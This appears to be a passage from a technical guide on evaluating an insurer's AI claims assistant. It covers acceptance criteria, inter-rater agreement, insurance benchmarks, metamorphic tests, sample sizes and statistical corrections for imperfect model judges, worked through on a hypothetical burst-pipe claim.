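The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to sixteen months, so a life or health insurer should confirm the date now in force. For insurers' other AI systems, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) published an opinion in August 2025 on how existing insurance law applies. Imsirovic describes EIOPA's approach as risk-based and proportionate, and in that respect close to the NAIC's bulletin. A household claims assistant is not high-risk under the Act, but it could still be on the list of high-risk models in an American examination, because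 that list depends on the insurer's own assessment rather than on uses named in law.

Banks have had inventories and independent validation for longer. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, two US bank supervisors, issued guidance on model risk, the danger of losses or bad decisions from wrong or misused models. They expected banks to list their models, have people other than the developers challenge them, and keep checking results against what happened. Much of this carries over to the claim assistant, but the guidance defined a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates. That definition arguably includes the proposed payment of £2,550, but it excludes the paragraph telling the customer why her policy doesn't cover the pipe.

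## Writing acceptance criteria and building the test cases

The insurer has now listed the claim assistant and rated its inherent risk as high. Before testing it, someone has to write down what makes a letter acceptable, and a stored copy of one good letter isn't enough. In *Using AI to Test AI*, Seshadri and Hornsby propose that a second language model compare each draft of a claim-update email with an expected one and score it, for example from 1 to 10. But a score of 7 is hard to act on, because it could mean that the letter is a little stiff or that it offers £400 too much. True-or-false statements about the letter work better, because a failed statement identifies the fault.

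### From "accurate and clear" to statements a tester can check

A claims manager might want the letter for claim 1047 to be accurate, clear and fair, but two handlers who agree with that could still pass different letters. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) set stricter rules for the finance and law professionals who wrote 19,356 criteria for its 1,100 test tasks. Each criterion had to test exactly one thing, be true or false, and contain all the information needed to judge it. Most readers had to be able to agree on whether it was met. Together, the criteria had to cover everything in a perfect answer without penalising the same mistake twice.

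For an insurer, the most useful of these rules is probably the one about including all the information. "The payment is correct" sends the judge back to the policy, where they may make the same mistake as the assistant. Anyone can check "The payment is £2,550.00", and so can a line of code. The list for claim 1047 might look like this:

| Criterion | Severity if false |
|---|---|
| The payment is £2,550.00 | Critical |
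| The letter contains no promise to pay for anything else | Critical |
| The reason for leaving out the £400 is the exclusion of pipe repairs | Serious |
| The letter gives the excess as £250 | Serious |
| The letter explains how to complain | Serious |
| The customer's name matches the claim file | Minor |
| The letter fits on one page | Minor |

Writing specific criteria for every test claim takes much longer than writing one general list. The best evidence that it is worth the effort comes from medicine. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took AI-written answers to medical questions, planted one error in a copy of each, and scored both versions against existing lists of criteria. On all three benchmarks they used (fixed sets of tasks for comparing models), the most common result was a tie. On HealthBench, for which physicians wrote the criteria, the original answer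 beat the faulty one 60% of the time, counting a tie as half a win, compared with 50% expected by chance. Question-specific criteria did somewhat better than general ones, at 61% against 54%.

The errors that the criteria missed most often included wrong doses and numerical thresholds, although clinicians who reviewed a sample agreed that such errors mattered. A wrong payment is the same kind of error, one wrong number in a text that otherwise reads well. The researchers hadn't checked the original answers for errors, so some comparisons may have been between two faulty answers. But they found a similar pattern in a separate experiment with known correct answers. When they removed the fact-checking criteria from the most detailed lists, ties on the hardest cases rose from 3.6% to 39%.

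Joining several requirements in one criterion can make scores too low or too high. Suppose a criterion requires a letter to give the right payment, exclusion and excess. A letter that gets only two of them right receives no marks. If the criterion instead requires "at least one of" the three, a letter with only the right excess receives full marks. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) split criteria like these in medical benchmarks and had the same grader mark the same answers again. On the affected conversations in one benchmark, splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points, while splitting those that required everything raised scores by 19.

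Across that benchmark, the net change was under three points, and the six models they compared stayed in the same order. That is reassuring for someone choosing between models, but less so for an insurer with a fixed pass mark, because a change of two or three points in the average could decide whether the assistant passes. Dixit and Hosseini also point out that a bundled criterion may be what its writer intended. If a letter is useless without the right payment, the insurer should make that explicit in the severity it assigns to the error.

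### How serious each error is

The *PRBench* professionals rated each criterion at one of six levels, from critically important to critically detrimental, then gave it a weight between −10 and 10. *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, subtracts five points for failing a safety criterion and one for failing a formatting criterion, so that good formatting can't make up for a dangerous answer.

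Weights help, but if the scores are added up, a draft can still make up for a serious failure by meeting less important criteria. Suppose the insurer gives ten points for each critical criterion in the table above, four for each serious one and one for each minor one, 34 in all. A letter that is perfect except for the wrong payment scores 24, while a letter with the right payment that fails all three serious criteria scores 22. Few claims managers would accept that ranking. It is safer to fail any draft that has a critical error and to count serious and minor errors separately.

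Grading severity is also a matter of judgement. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI scribes (software that writes up medical consultations), had a physician grade the severity of 20 facts without seeing the grades that two language models had agreed on. The physician gave the same grade in 14 cases and was one grade away in the other six, but agreed on only three of the seven facts that the models had graded critical. The sample is tiny, and the single physician had also written the grading rules. Still, four of the six disagreements were over whether a fact was critical, and these would most affect an insurer that fails every draft with a critical error.

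Written definitions should reduce such disagreements. The insurer might call an error critical if the customer would receive the wrong amount or decision, or if the company would break the law. An error might be serious if it stopped the customer from understanding or challenging the decision, and minor otherwise. The definitions should also specify whether a £5 overpayment is critical, since the question will come up.

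### Whether the experts agree

Two claims handlers should now label a sample of letters independently, without seeing each other's answers. If they often disagree, no test can tell whether the assistant is right. Suppose they each accept or reject the same 100 letters:

| | Second handler accepts | Second handler rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **First handler accepts** | 80 | 5 |
| **First handler rejects** | 10 | 5 |

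They agree on 85 letters, which sounds good. But both accept most letters, so they would often agree even if they labelled at random. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.85, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each handler accepts. The first handler accepts 85% of the letters and the second accepts 90%, so by chance they would both accept 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5% and both reject 0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5%. That makes $p_e$ 0.78 and kappa 0.07 / 0.22, or about 0.32. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The low figure reflects real disagreement about which letters to reject, since both handlers rejected only five of the 20 letters that at least one of them rejected.

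Kappa also depends on how common faulty letters are, a limitation that *Understanding interobserver agreement* (2005) mentions. If each handler had accepted half the letters and they had still agreed on 85, kappa would have been 0.70. An insurer should therefore keep the whole table as well as kappa.

Experts agree more readily on criteria than on whether an answer meets them. For *PRBench*, independent experts endorsed 93.9% of the criteria as valid, but when pairs of experts applied criteria to model answers in 101 tasks, their average kappa was only 0.59. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases that more than one of them had graded. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that differences in how strict individual physicians were explained very little of this disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the question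 more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. However, these problems with the question accounted for only about 3% of the variation, most of which remained unexplained.

Handlers may disagree about a claim because the file is incomplete, which the insurer can fix. If the customer in claim 1047 writes that the pipe "had been dripping a bit since Christmas" and the file contains no plumber's report, one handler may assume a burst and another a slow leak. The test's author can either add the report or make asking for one the correct result. If the handlers still disagree when the file is complete, the policy wording itself may be unclear, in which case a claims manager has to choose an interpretation and write it down.

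Some published tests use only one expert. *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (2026) used a model judge and tuned it to agree with manual labels more than 95% of the time on samples of 100 runs. A single expert had supplied all the labels, so the judge may also have learned that expert's mistakes.

### A claim as a chain of small decisions

A claim decision can contain dozens of judgements, and a tester who looks only at the final payment sees none of them. *InsClaimBench* (2026), which researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities published in October, tests the whole chain for car, property and health insurance. It has four levels:

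- **Atomic rules** are single true-or-false questions, such as whether the loss happened while the policy was in force.
- **Three modules** group the questions. One covers whether the contract and the claimant qualify, another covers what happened and what caused it, and the last covers conditions, exclusions and exceptions.
- **The payout decision** is whether to pay anything.
- **The amount** is how much to pay.

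Fixed formulas, which insurance experts wrote, connect the levels. An exclusion, for example, blocks payment only when

$$X = e \wedge k \wedge v \wedge \neg z$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". The facts described in the exclusion must be present ($e$), they must have the required connection to the loss ($k$), the exclusion must be legally effective ($v$), and no exception may apply ($z$).

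In the paper's worked example, a patient submits a medical bill for 24,000 yuan. The treatment took place during the policy's waiting period, which would normally rule out payment, but an exception for accidents applies. The policy doesn't cover 2,000 yuan of the bill, and other compensation has already paid 10,000. Of the remaining 12,000 yuan, the policy pays half of the first 10,000 and all of the rest, for a total of 7,000. If the answer to "does the accident exception apply?" changes from true to false, the payment drops to zero.

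Claim 1047 needs a slightly different formula, because the exclusion removes one item from the claim and leaves the rest. The insurer could ask about each item separately, setting $c_i$ to 1 if the policy covers item $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and calculate

$$\text{payment} = \max\left(0,\ \sum_i c_i x_i - 250\right)$$

where $x_i$ is the cost of the item. With £2,800 covered and £400 not covered, the result is £2,550. Ordinary code can do the sum, so the difficult part of the test is whether the assistant gets each $c_i$ right.

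*InsClaimBench* has 3,780 cases in 375 families. Each family has one claim and several variants that change selected facts. Claims experts and language models extracted rules from policies and laws. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol then wrote claim files with evidence for each rule's intended answer, and formulas produced the correct decisions and amounts.

To check the result, four claims experts, in two pairs, worked through about a tenth of the families without seeing the reference answers. The experts in each pair agreed on about 91% of rule judgements, with kappas of 0.82 and 0.81. In the second pair, both experts answered "true" 3,167 times and "false" 1,481 times, and they disagreed 443 times. They agreed 91.3% of the time, compared with the 55.4% expected by chance. Their agreement is much stronger than that of the invented handlers above, although the percentages are only six points apart, because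 the experts' answers were more evenly divided between true and false.

The researchers then tested six models, including GPT-5.6-Sol:

| Measure | Six models | Claims experts |
|---|---|---|
| Single rules right | 87.1–95.5% | 94.0% |
| Every rule in a case right | 14.7–36.9% | 92.5% |
| Payout decision right | 74.2–80.2% | 96.8% |
| Decision and amount both right | 47.5–73.2% | 96.3% (amount alone) |

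An amount counted as right if it was within one yuan, or within 0.01% for larger payments. The experts got 6% of the rules wrong, but all those errors fell in 7.5% of the cases, so they must have got well over half the rules wrong in the average faulty case. This is odd, and the paper doesn't explain it. The experts may have misread a few claims completely, but it is best not to rely too heavily on the figure of 92.5% for cases without errors.

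### How small errors add up

The best model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judged 95.5% of single rules correctly, slightly better than the experts, but got every rule right in only 36.9% of cases. Most of that drop is simple arithmetic. The benchmark has 86,656 rule judgements in 3,780 cases, or about 23 per case. If each judgement has a 95.5% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 23 right is

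$$0.955^{23} \approx 0.35$$

which is close to the observed figure. To get every rule right in 95% of cases, a model would need to be right on about 99.8% of single rules. A supplier's claim of "95% accuracy" therefore means little until the insurer knows what the 95% counts.

Errors aren't always independent, though. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash judged 87.1% of the rules correctly, which by the same calculation should give a perfect result in about 4% of cases. It got 26.5% of cases completely right because many of its errors fell in the same cases. Kimi-K2.6 was more accurate on single rules, at 89.3%, but got only 14.7% of cases completely right. Clustered errors are easier to manage if the insurer can identify the claims where they occur and send those to a handler. A test report should therefore include the share of claims with no errors as well as the average accuracy per rule.

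### Right payments with wrong answers behind them

GPT-5.6-Sol made the right payout decision in 80% of cases, but it got at least one rule wrong in 60% of those. It got both the decision and every rule right in 32% of all cases.

This happens partly because many rule errors don't affect the outcome. If a claim fails for two reasons, a model can miss one and still refuse it correctly. Errors can also cancel out. Suppose the assistant overlooks the pipe exclusion in claim 1047 and takes an excess of £650 from another customer's policy. Then £3,200 less £650 gives the correct payment of £2,550, and a test that checks only the payment passes. Overlooking the exclusion may lead to a wrong payment on the next burst pipe claim, and the letter would give this customer the wrong excess. The criteria for the excess and the exclusion would catch both errors.

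*InsClaimBench* used separate requests for the rules, the modules and the decision, so a model hadn't seen its earlier answers about the rules when it made its decision. The results therefore can't show how the models reached their payments. They do show that a model's answers about the same claim are often inconsistent, but an insurer needs to test the answers that its own application uses. That is much easier if the assistant has to record an answer to each question before code calculates the payment.

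All six models were least accurate at the level of what had happened and what had caused it, scoring 70% to 76%. Errors at that level were usually less likely to accompany a wrong payout decision than errors about eligibility or coverage. In property claims, one of the most persistent mistakes was about whether an expense falls under an exclusion, the question that decides the pipe example. GPT-5.6-Sol got that rule wrong in 44% of property cases.

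GPT-5.6-Sol was tested on cases it had written, and a model may interpret evidence more easily when it is presented in its own style. To check for this, the researchers had DeepSeek-V4-Pro generate a second set of cases. Accuracy on payout decisions changed by no more than 1.09 percentage points for any model and type of insurance, and chance could explain all the differences. This is good evidence that the choice of generator made little difference to payout decisions, but the check didn't cover single rules, where GPT-5.6-Sol had its clearest lead over most of the other models. Both sets are also synthetic, and the models might do worse on real claim files, which have missing pages and contradictory statements from customers.

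### Tests that need no reference answer

Experts' time is expensive, and an insurer can't ask them to work out the right payment for every test claim. Metamorphic tests, which compare related outputs, reduce the need for it. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define the underlying rule as

$$R_i(x_1, x_2) \Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1), f(x_2))$$

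If two inputs have a relation $R_i$, their outputs must have a matching relation $R_o$. For example, if one input is a paraphrase of the other, the payments must be equal.

The method suits insurance because the law works by comparison. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022) takes the idea from legal precedent, under which similar cases should get similar rulings. *Metamorphic Debugging for Accountable Software* (2024) gives one rule for American tax programs: a married person who files jointly and has a disabled spouse must get at least as much benefit as a similar person whose spouse isn't disabled. A tester can check this rule without knowing either person's correct tax bill.

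Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, describe a widely used framework called CheckList, which includes tests where the output should stay the same and tests where it should move in a known direction. For the claim letter, the insurer can build both from claim 1047 by changing one fact:

| Changed fact | Correct response | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
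| The plumber's report describes a slow leak over several months, which this policy excludes | The payment drops from £2,550 to nothing, and the reason changes | The letter still offers £2,550, because the customer wrote "burst pipe" |
| The new pipe costs £600 instead of £400 | The payment doesn't change | The offer rises by £200, because the assistant has missed the exclusion |

The second pair detects the missed exclusion, which the earlier test with a higher excess did not. When the pipe costs more, the assistant raises its offer from £2,950 to £3,150, so it fails the test. One relation is rarely enough, so a tester should look for a pair that would expose each critical error on the list. Another useful pair consists of the original claim and a version in less fluent English with the same facts. The payment should be the same for both.

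An insurer needs pairs of claims in which the judgement should change as well as pairs in which it should stay the same, because an assistant that ignores the evidence passes every test in which nothing should change. *InsClaimBench* has 3,405 of these counterfactual pairs. Of the six models tested, Qwen3.5-27B was the best at keeping its module judgements when they should have stayed the same (94% of the time) and the worst at changing them when they should have changed (52%). Even when a model judged all the changed rules correctly and calculated the right payment for the original claim, it gave the wrong amount for the changed claim in 9% to 19% of pairs.

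Metamorphic tests have a high false alarm rate. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests on three language models, using 36 relations, and 18% failed. They examined 937 of the failures by hand and found that about 60% were real faults. Most of the others came from the ambiguity of language. A paraphrase generator, for instance, may change the meaning slightly. The tests also found some failures that conventional tests with labelled answers had missed, so the two methods complement each other. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3, are now old, and current ones would probably fail less often. False alarms should decline more slowly, because they come mainly from the tests.

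In insurance, false alarms can also come from a tester who doesn't know the policy well enough. For example, a tester may add "I was away for six weeks when it happened" to a claim and expect the payment to stay the same. If the policy limits cover for empty homes, the assistant is right to change its answer and the test is wrong. A claims handler should therefore approve each pair, which takes much less time than working out every payment. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that a failed pair doesn't lead the developer to a faulty line of code. The developer may be able to improve the prompt or add a guardrail, but the cause may lie inside the model.

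### Comparing generated texts with experts' texts

KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, measured how far generated texts departed from reference texts. KPMG's *Evaluation of Generative AI Using the Example of Insurance Companies* (2025) covers more than 200 texts on actuarial work, accounting and risk management. The reference texts came from insurance experts' public reports, and the model generated its texts from the same underlying data. KPMG scored the generated texts with an automatic measure of factual consistency and also had its own actuaries, risk managers and auditors check them.

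| Instructions to the model | Automatic measure | Experts' check |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompts | 57% | 60% |
| Prompts from KPMG's library | 76% | 78% |
| The same, with KPMG's meta-prompts | 98% | 99% |

Meta-prompts are more complex, layered instructions about the structure and context of the text. KPMG sells services of this kind, and the study recommends prompt libraries like KPMG's, so the company had an interest in the result. The first improvement, of 19 points, has a p-value of 0.1, so a difference at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if the library prompts had no effect. The second improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. KPMG doesn't name the model or say how many texts it used for each row or whether the reviewers knew which prompts had produced which text.

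Two judges who each accept 60% of the texts may accept different ones, so the close match between the two columns doesn't show that the automatic measure can stand in for an expert. To show that, KPMG would need to report how often the measure and the experts agreed on the same text, or a kappa. The study still shows that the quality of the prompts can matter a great deal, so an insurer should test the exact prompts it plans to use.

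### How a test set can mislead

Good criteria don't help much if the test cases are poorly chosen. In *InsClaimBench*, Kimi-K2.6 made the right payout decision in 87% of car claims and 70% of medical claims. An insurer with four car claims for every medical claim could expect about 83% overall, and one with the opposite mix about 73%, from the same model. The household insurer should draw most of its test claims at random from recent real ones, deliberately add rare and expensive kinds, and report the results for each kind separately. It should avoid picking tidy files. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers but split on borderline ones, so a set of easy cases will probably make both the experts and the assistant look more reliable than they are. Variants of one claim also provide less evidence than the same number of different claims.

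Answers can leak into the system under test. The reference texts in KPMG's study came from public reports, and a model may have seen some of them in training. Akyürek and colleagues published all 1,100 of their tasks but kept a separate private set to check for models that had learned the public answers. An insurer's private claims are less likely to be in training data, but they can leak in other ways. If the assistant searches old correspondence, it may find the letter that a handler sent for claim 1047 and copy the payment. A developer may paste a test claim into the prompt as an example, or adjust the prompt for weeks until those particular claims pass. The insurer should remove test claims from the search index and keep some hidden from the developers.

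Finally, criteria can reward style. A requirement that a letter be polite, well organised and complete is easy to write, and language models are very good at meeting it. Dixit and Hosseini list this among eight ways that criteria fail, and call a set of criteria "hackable" if an answer can score well without being much more correct. They couldn't establish how common the problem is. Five language models checking the same medical benchmark for it flagged between 1.6% and 41.9% of the conversations.

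An insurer can run a simpler check on its own criteria with the method Farrow and colleagues used in medicine. It takes a letter that passes, changes £2,550 to £2,950 and nothing else, and marks the letter again. If the letter still passes, the criteria need more work before anyone uses them to judge the assistant.

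## How many cases and repeated runs a conclusion needs

Suppose the insurer's criteria now catch the £400 mistake. A tester runs the claim assistant once on 200 recent claims, and eight of the letters contain a critical error. The observed error rate is 4%, but another 200 claims might easily have produced four errors or twelve. Even the same claims could give a different count if run again, because the assistant's output varies. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, notes that two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

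A single pass of the claim assistant is more like an opinion poll than a unit test, so the tester needs to know how far off the result could be.

### The range around an error rate

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random draw from a much larger pool that nobody can see in full. For the insurer, that pool is all the claims it might receive. If a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ independent letters contain an error, the standard error of that share is

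$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

and the range from 1.96 standard errors below $\hat{p}$ to 1.96 above it is a 95% confidence interval. If the tester repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. For eight errors in 200 letters, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points and the interval runs from 1.3% to 6.7%. This formula is rough when there are few errors. The Wilson interval, which most statistics software offers, is more reliable and gives 2.0% to 7.7%. In either case the true rate could be 6%, or 1,200 faulty letters a year for an insurer that sends 20,000.

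Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many claims. NAIC's *Revisions to Section D. Standards of Chapter 14—Sampling* (2014), a draft for insurance examiners, gives a sample size of 1,067 files for estimating a rate to within three percentage points either way if the true rate is 50%, but only 203 if it is 5%. However, three points is a wide margin for a rate of 5%.

### When a test finds no errors

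With no errors, the formula above gives a standard error of zero, as if the tester had proved the assistant perfect. A better approach is to find the highest error rate that would still leave a reasonable chance of a clean result. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent letters without an error is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper 95% limit of

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

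So no errors in 300 letters leaves a limit of about 1%, and no errors in 30 leaves a limit of about 10%. If the tester does find an error, the same limit takes many more letters:

| Error rate to rule out | Letters needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% or more | about 3,000 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

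The tester should choose the number of letters before starting. Someone who keeps adding letters until the result looks good enough has more than a 5% chance of approving a bad system.

The limit also depends on the letters being independent and on the grader noticing errors. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) reports that one version of a code-reviewing system made no false claims among the 178 it produced. The usual calculation gives an upper limit of about 2% on the rate of false claims, but Kwon declines to use it because the claims came from only eight files and the grader hadn't reached a verdict on every claim.

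### Right on average and right every time

If an assistant gets a claim right 95% of the time and runs are independent, its chance of getting the claim right every time is $0.95^5$ = 77% over five runs and 60% over ten. A success rate for "every run" therefore can't be interpreted without the number of runs.

The average alone can't show how the errors are spread across claims. Suppose a tester runs 100 claims five times each and 95% of the letters are right. If every claim has the same 5% chance of an error on each run, about 77 claims will be right in all five runs. If the assistant instead gets the same five claims wrong every time and the rest right, 95 claims will be right in all five runs. The second pattern is much easier to manage, because the insurer can look for what the five claims have in common and send similar ones to a handler.

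The average is the right figure for predicting how many customers will receive a wrong letter, since each customer normally gets only one letter. For critical criteria, a regulated business also needs success every time, so these criteria call for the strict rule from Dobslaw and colleagues. Two customers with the same loss should get the same payment, and the insurer will struggle to defend a refusal if a second run of the same claim produces an offer.

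Even a strict rule can miss many errors if it is applied to only a few runs. The test for claim 1047 in the first section used ten drafts. If the assistant gets that claim wrong one time in fifty, ten drafts have only an 18% chance of including a wrong one. The tester would need 149 drafts for a 95% chance. Checking that many is practical if code checks the payment, but rarely if a handler has to read each letter.

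For the same total number of runs, testing new claims also reduces error more than repeating old ones. In an example from Miller, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Running each question twice cuts the variance of the average (the square of its standard error) by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. On the same assumptions, 500 claims run once give a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, while 100 claims run five times give 3.4. A sensible plan is to run most claims once and a smaller random set many times to check consistency.

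Lowering the temperature to make results steadier is a mistake unless the assistant will also run at that temperature in use. Miller warns that a lower temperature changes the model's behaviour and can turn variation between runs into larger differences between questions, which repeated runs can't reduce.

### Comparing two versions on the same claims

Suppose a developer rewrites the prompt. On the same 300 claims, the old version gets 276 letters right (92%) and the new one 285 (95%). If the tester treats these as two unrelated samples, the difference is 3 points with an interval from −0.9 to +6.9, so the new prompt could be worse. But some claims are hard for both versions, and comparing the results claim by claim removes much of that shared variation:

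| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 274 | 2 |
| **Old version wrong** | 11 | 13 |

Only the 13 claims on which the versions differ can show which is better. If the prompts were equally good, each of these claims would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 2 would be 0.022 (McNemar's exact test). The paired interval for the improvement runs from 0.7 to 5.3 points, which is good evidence that the new prompt is better on average. Someone should still read the two letters that only the new version got wrong, in case one of them contains a worse kind of error.

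The tester should run both versions over the same period, preferably alternating between them, because a supplier's update between the two runs would look like an effect of the prompt. It also helps to compare the old version with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test, using two samples from the same model, and sets limits in advance within which a difference doesn't count as meaningful. Those limits matter if the insurer wants to show that a cheaper model is no worse, because a test may find no significant difference only because it included too few claims.

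### Variants of one claim

The metamorphic tests described earlier can turn 30 claims into 300 test cases. If the assistant misreads the exclusion in one version of claim 1047, though, it will probably misread it in the other nine. A common approximation for the number of independent cases is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of variants per claim and $\rho$ measures how closely their results move together, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten variants and a $\rho$ of 0.5, the 300 cases are worth about 55. If none of them fails, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 5%, not 1%.

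Miller measured this effect on real benchmarks. On a set of 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, allowing for the shared questions raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so the 2,500 questions gave only about as much precision as 700 independent ones. Allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Many published results seem to have this problem or similar ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

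Kwon's study shows how a statistically significant result can disappear. Kwon planted a fault in each of eight code files and had several versions of an AI reviewing system examine every file three times, for 24 reviews per version. A version that made one pass over the code found the fault in 14 reviews, and a version that made two passes found it in 22. A standard test that treats all 24 reviews as independent gives a p-value of 0.017, below the usual 0.05 threshold. A comparison between a different two-pass version and an outside tool gave 0.019.

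The three reviews of a file were far from independent. With Kwon's own versions, the system found the fault in either all three reviews or none for 17 of the 24 combinations of file and version. Kwon therefore compared the versions file by file. The two-pass version did better on five files and the versions tied on three. If the versions were equally good, the chance that all five differences would point the same way is 2 in 32, or 0.0625. The other p-value rose to 0.109. Neither is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Even if the reviews are treated as independent, neither result is significant once Kwon allows for having made four comparisons, since more comparisons mean more chances of a lucky result.

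Variation between runs further weakened the comparison. Two of the versions used identical stored prompts for their first pass, yet one found the fault in 15 reviews and the other in 20. The second pass added only three more for the first version and two for the other. Kwon concludes that the study was too small to detect a moderate effect, so its results don't rule one out. Kwon estimates that a new study would need 12 to 25 files, depending on the size of the effect. Reviewing the same eight files more times wouldn't make up for having too few files.

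This is one author's study on homemade test files, so it can't reliably show whether a second pass helps. The lesson about counting still holds because it follows from the published results for each file. An insurer should count claims as well as test cases, and calculate its intervals by resampling whole claims with all their variants.

### Correcting for an imperfect grader

So far the grader has made no mistakes. A model judge can mark thousands of letters cheaply, but it misses some faulty ones and flags some good ones. Its sensitivity is its detection rate, and its specificity is the share of correct letters that it accepts, or one minus its false alarm rate. An insurer can measure both with planted faults. If the true share of faulty letters is $\theta$, the judge will flag

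$$f = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \theta)$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{f + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the same steps for model judges. If the judge flags 10% of letters, with a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.94, the estimated share of faulty letters is 0.04 / 0.81, or about 4.9%. In 1,000 letters, about 49 would be faulty, and the judge would flag 43 of them along with 57 good ones. The raw figure of 10% is about twice the estimated rate because most of the flags are false alarms.

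The corrected figure needs an interval that allows for uncertainty about the judge itself. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide one. Without their small-sample adjustments, it gives these margins around 4.9%:

| Evidence | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Judge marks 10,000 letters; tested on 100 faulty and 100 good ones | ±5.5 points |
| Judge marks 10,000 letters; tested on 100 faulty and 500 good ones | ±2.6 points |
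| The same, but with a specificity of 0.99 | ±1.2 points |
| No judge; handlers mark 600 random letters | ±1.7 points |

When errors are rare, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate, so most of the effort of testing the judge should go into good letters. Handlers who mark 600 random letters themselves get a better estimate than this judge gives from 10,000, unless its specificity is much higher. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) also find that a judge beats direct human marking only above a certain quality, and they turn the correction into a test of whether the failure rate is below a set limit. With a limit of 5%, the system would pass only if the judge in the second row flagged fewer than about 8.3% of the letters, which corresponds to an estimated error rate of 2.8%. The gap between 2.8% and 5% allows for the uncertainty.

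The correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than one, because the formula divides by their sum minus one, called Youden's J. When J is 0.81, the division multiplies any error in the measured rates by 1.2. For a judge that catches 60% of faulty letters and accepts 60% of good ones, J is 0.2 and the multiplier is 5. The formula can also give impossible answers. If the judge in the example had flagged only 4% of letters, the estimate would be −2.5%, a sign of chance variation or of a false alarm rate that doesn't apply to these letters.

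A judge's error rates may also differ from one system to another. Lee and colleagues show that an insurer can reuse the error rates on a new set of letters if they depend only on whether a letter is correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports cases where they also depended on which model wrote the answer. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Using shared error rates in that subject led to a comparison that favoured the wrong model with high confidence. An insurer that changes its supplier's model should therefore test the judge again on the new model's letters.

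*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this correction. The researchers had a language model decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The researchers corrected its results on 65,704 pairs and resampled whole papers to get the intervals. They list as a limitation that the correction assumes constant error rates.

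### Financial auditors already sample this way

To check whether staff approved payments properly, an auditor takes a sample of payments and counts those without an approval, a method called attribute sampling. Under PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US body that oversees listed companies' auditors, the auditor first sets a tolerable rate, the highest failure rate that would still let them rely on the control as planned. In the standard's example, the tolerable rate is 5%. If a sample of 60 contains no failures, the auditor may accept the risk that the true rate is above 5%. If it contains two or more, the auditor may decide that the risk is too great. The upper confidence limit on the true rate is 4.9% with no failures, 7.7% with one and 10.1% with two.

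Much of the standard would apply to the claim assistant with little change. Auditors usually count an item as a failure if they can't test it, and an insurer could do the same with a letter whose log is missing. Auditors also distinguish sampling risk, the chance that a sample is unrepresentative, from nonsampling risk, which includes failing to recognise an error in a document they have read. A larger sample reduces only sampling risk.

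An invoice stays the same however often the auditor reads it, but a letter on file is only one of those the assistant might have written. A sample of sent letters measures what customers received. It can predict what later customers will receive only if the system stays the same. NAIC's draft warns examiners not to extend a result from a Chicago office to one in Philadelphia, and it is no safer to extend a result from before a model update to letters written after it.

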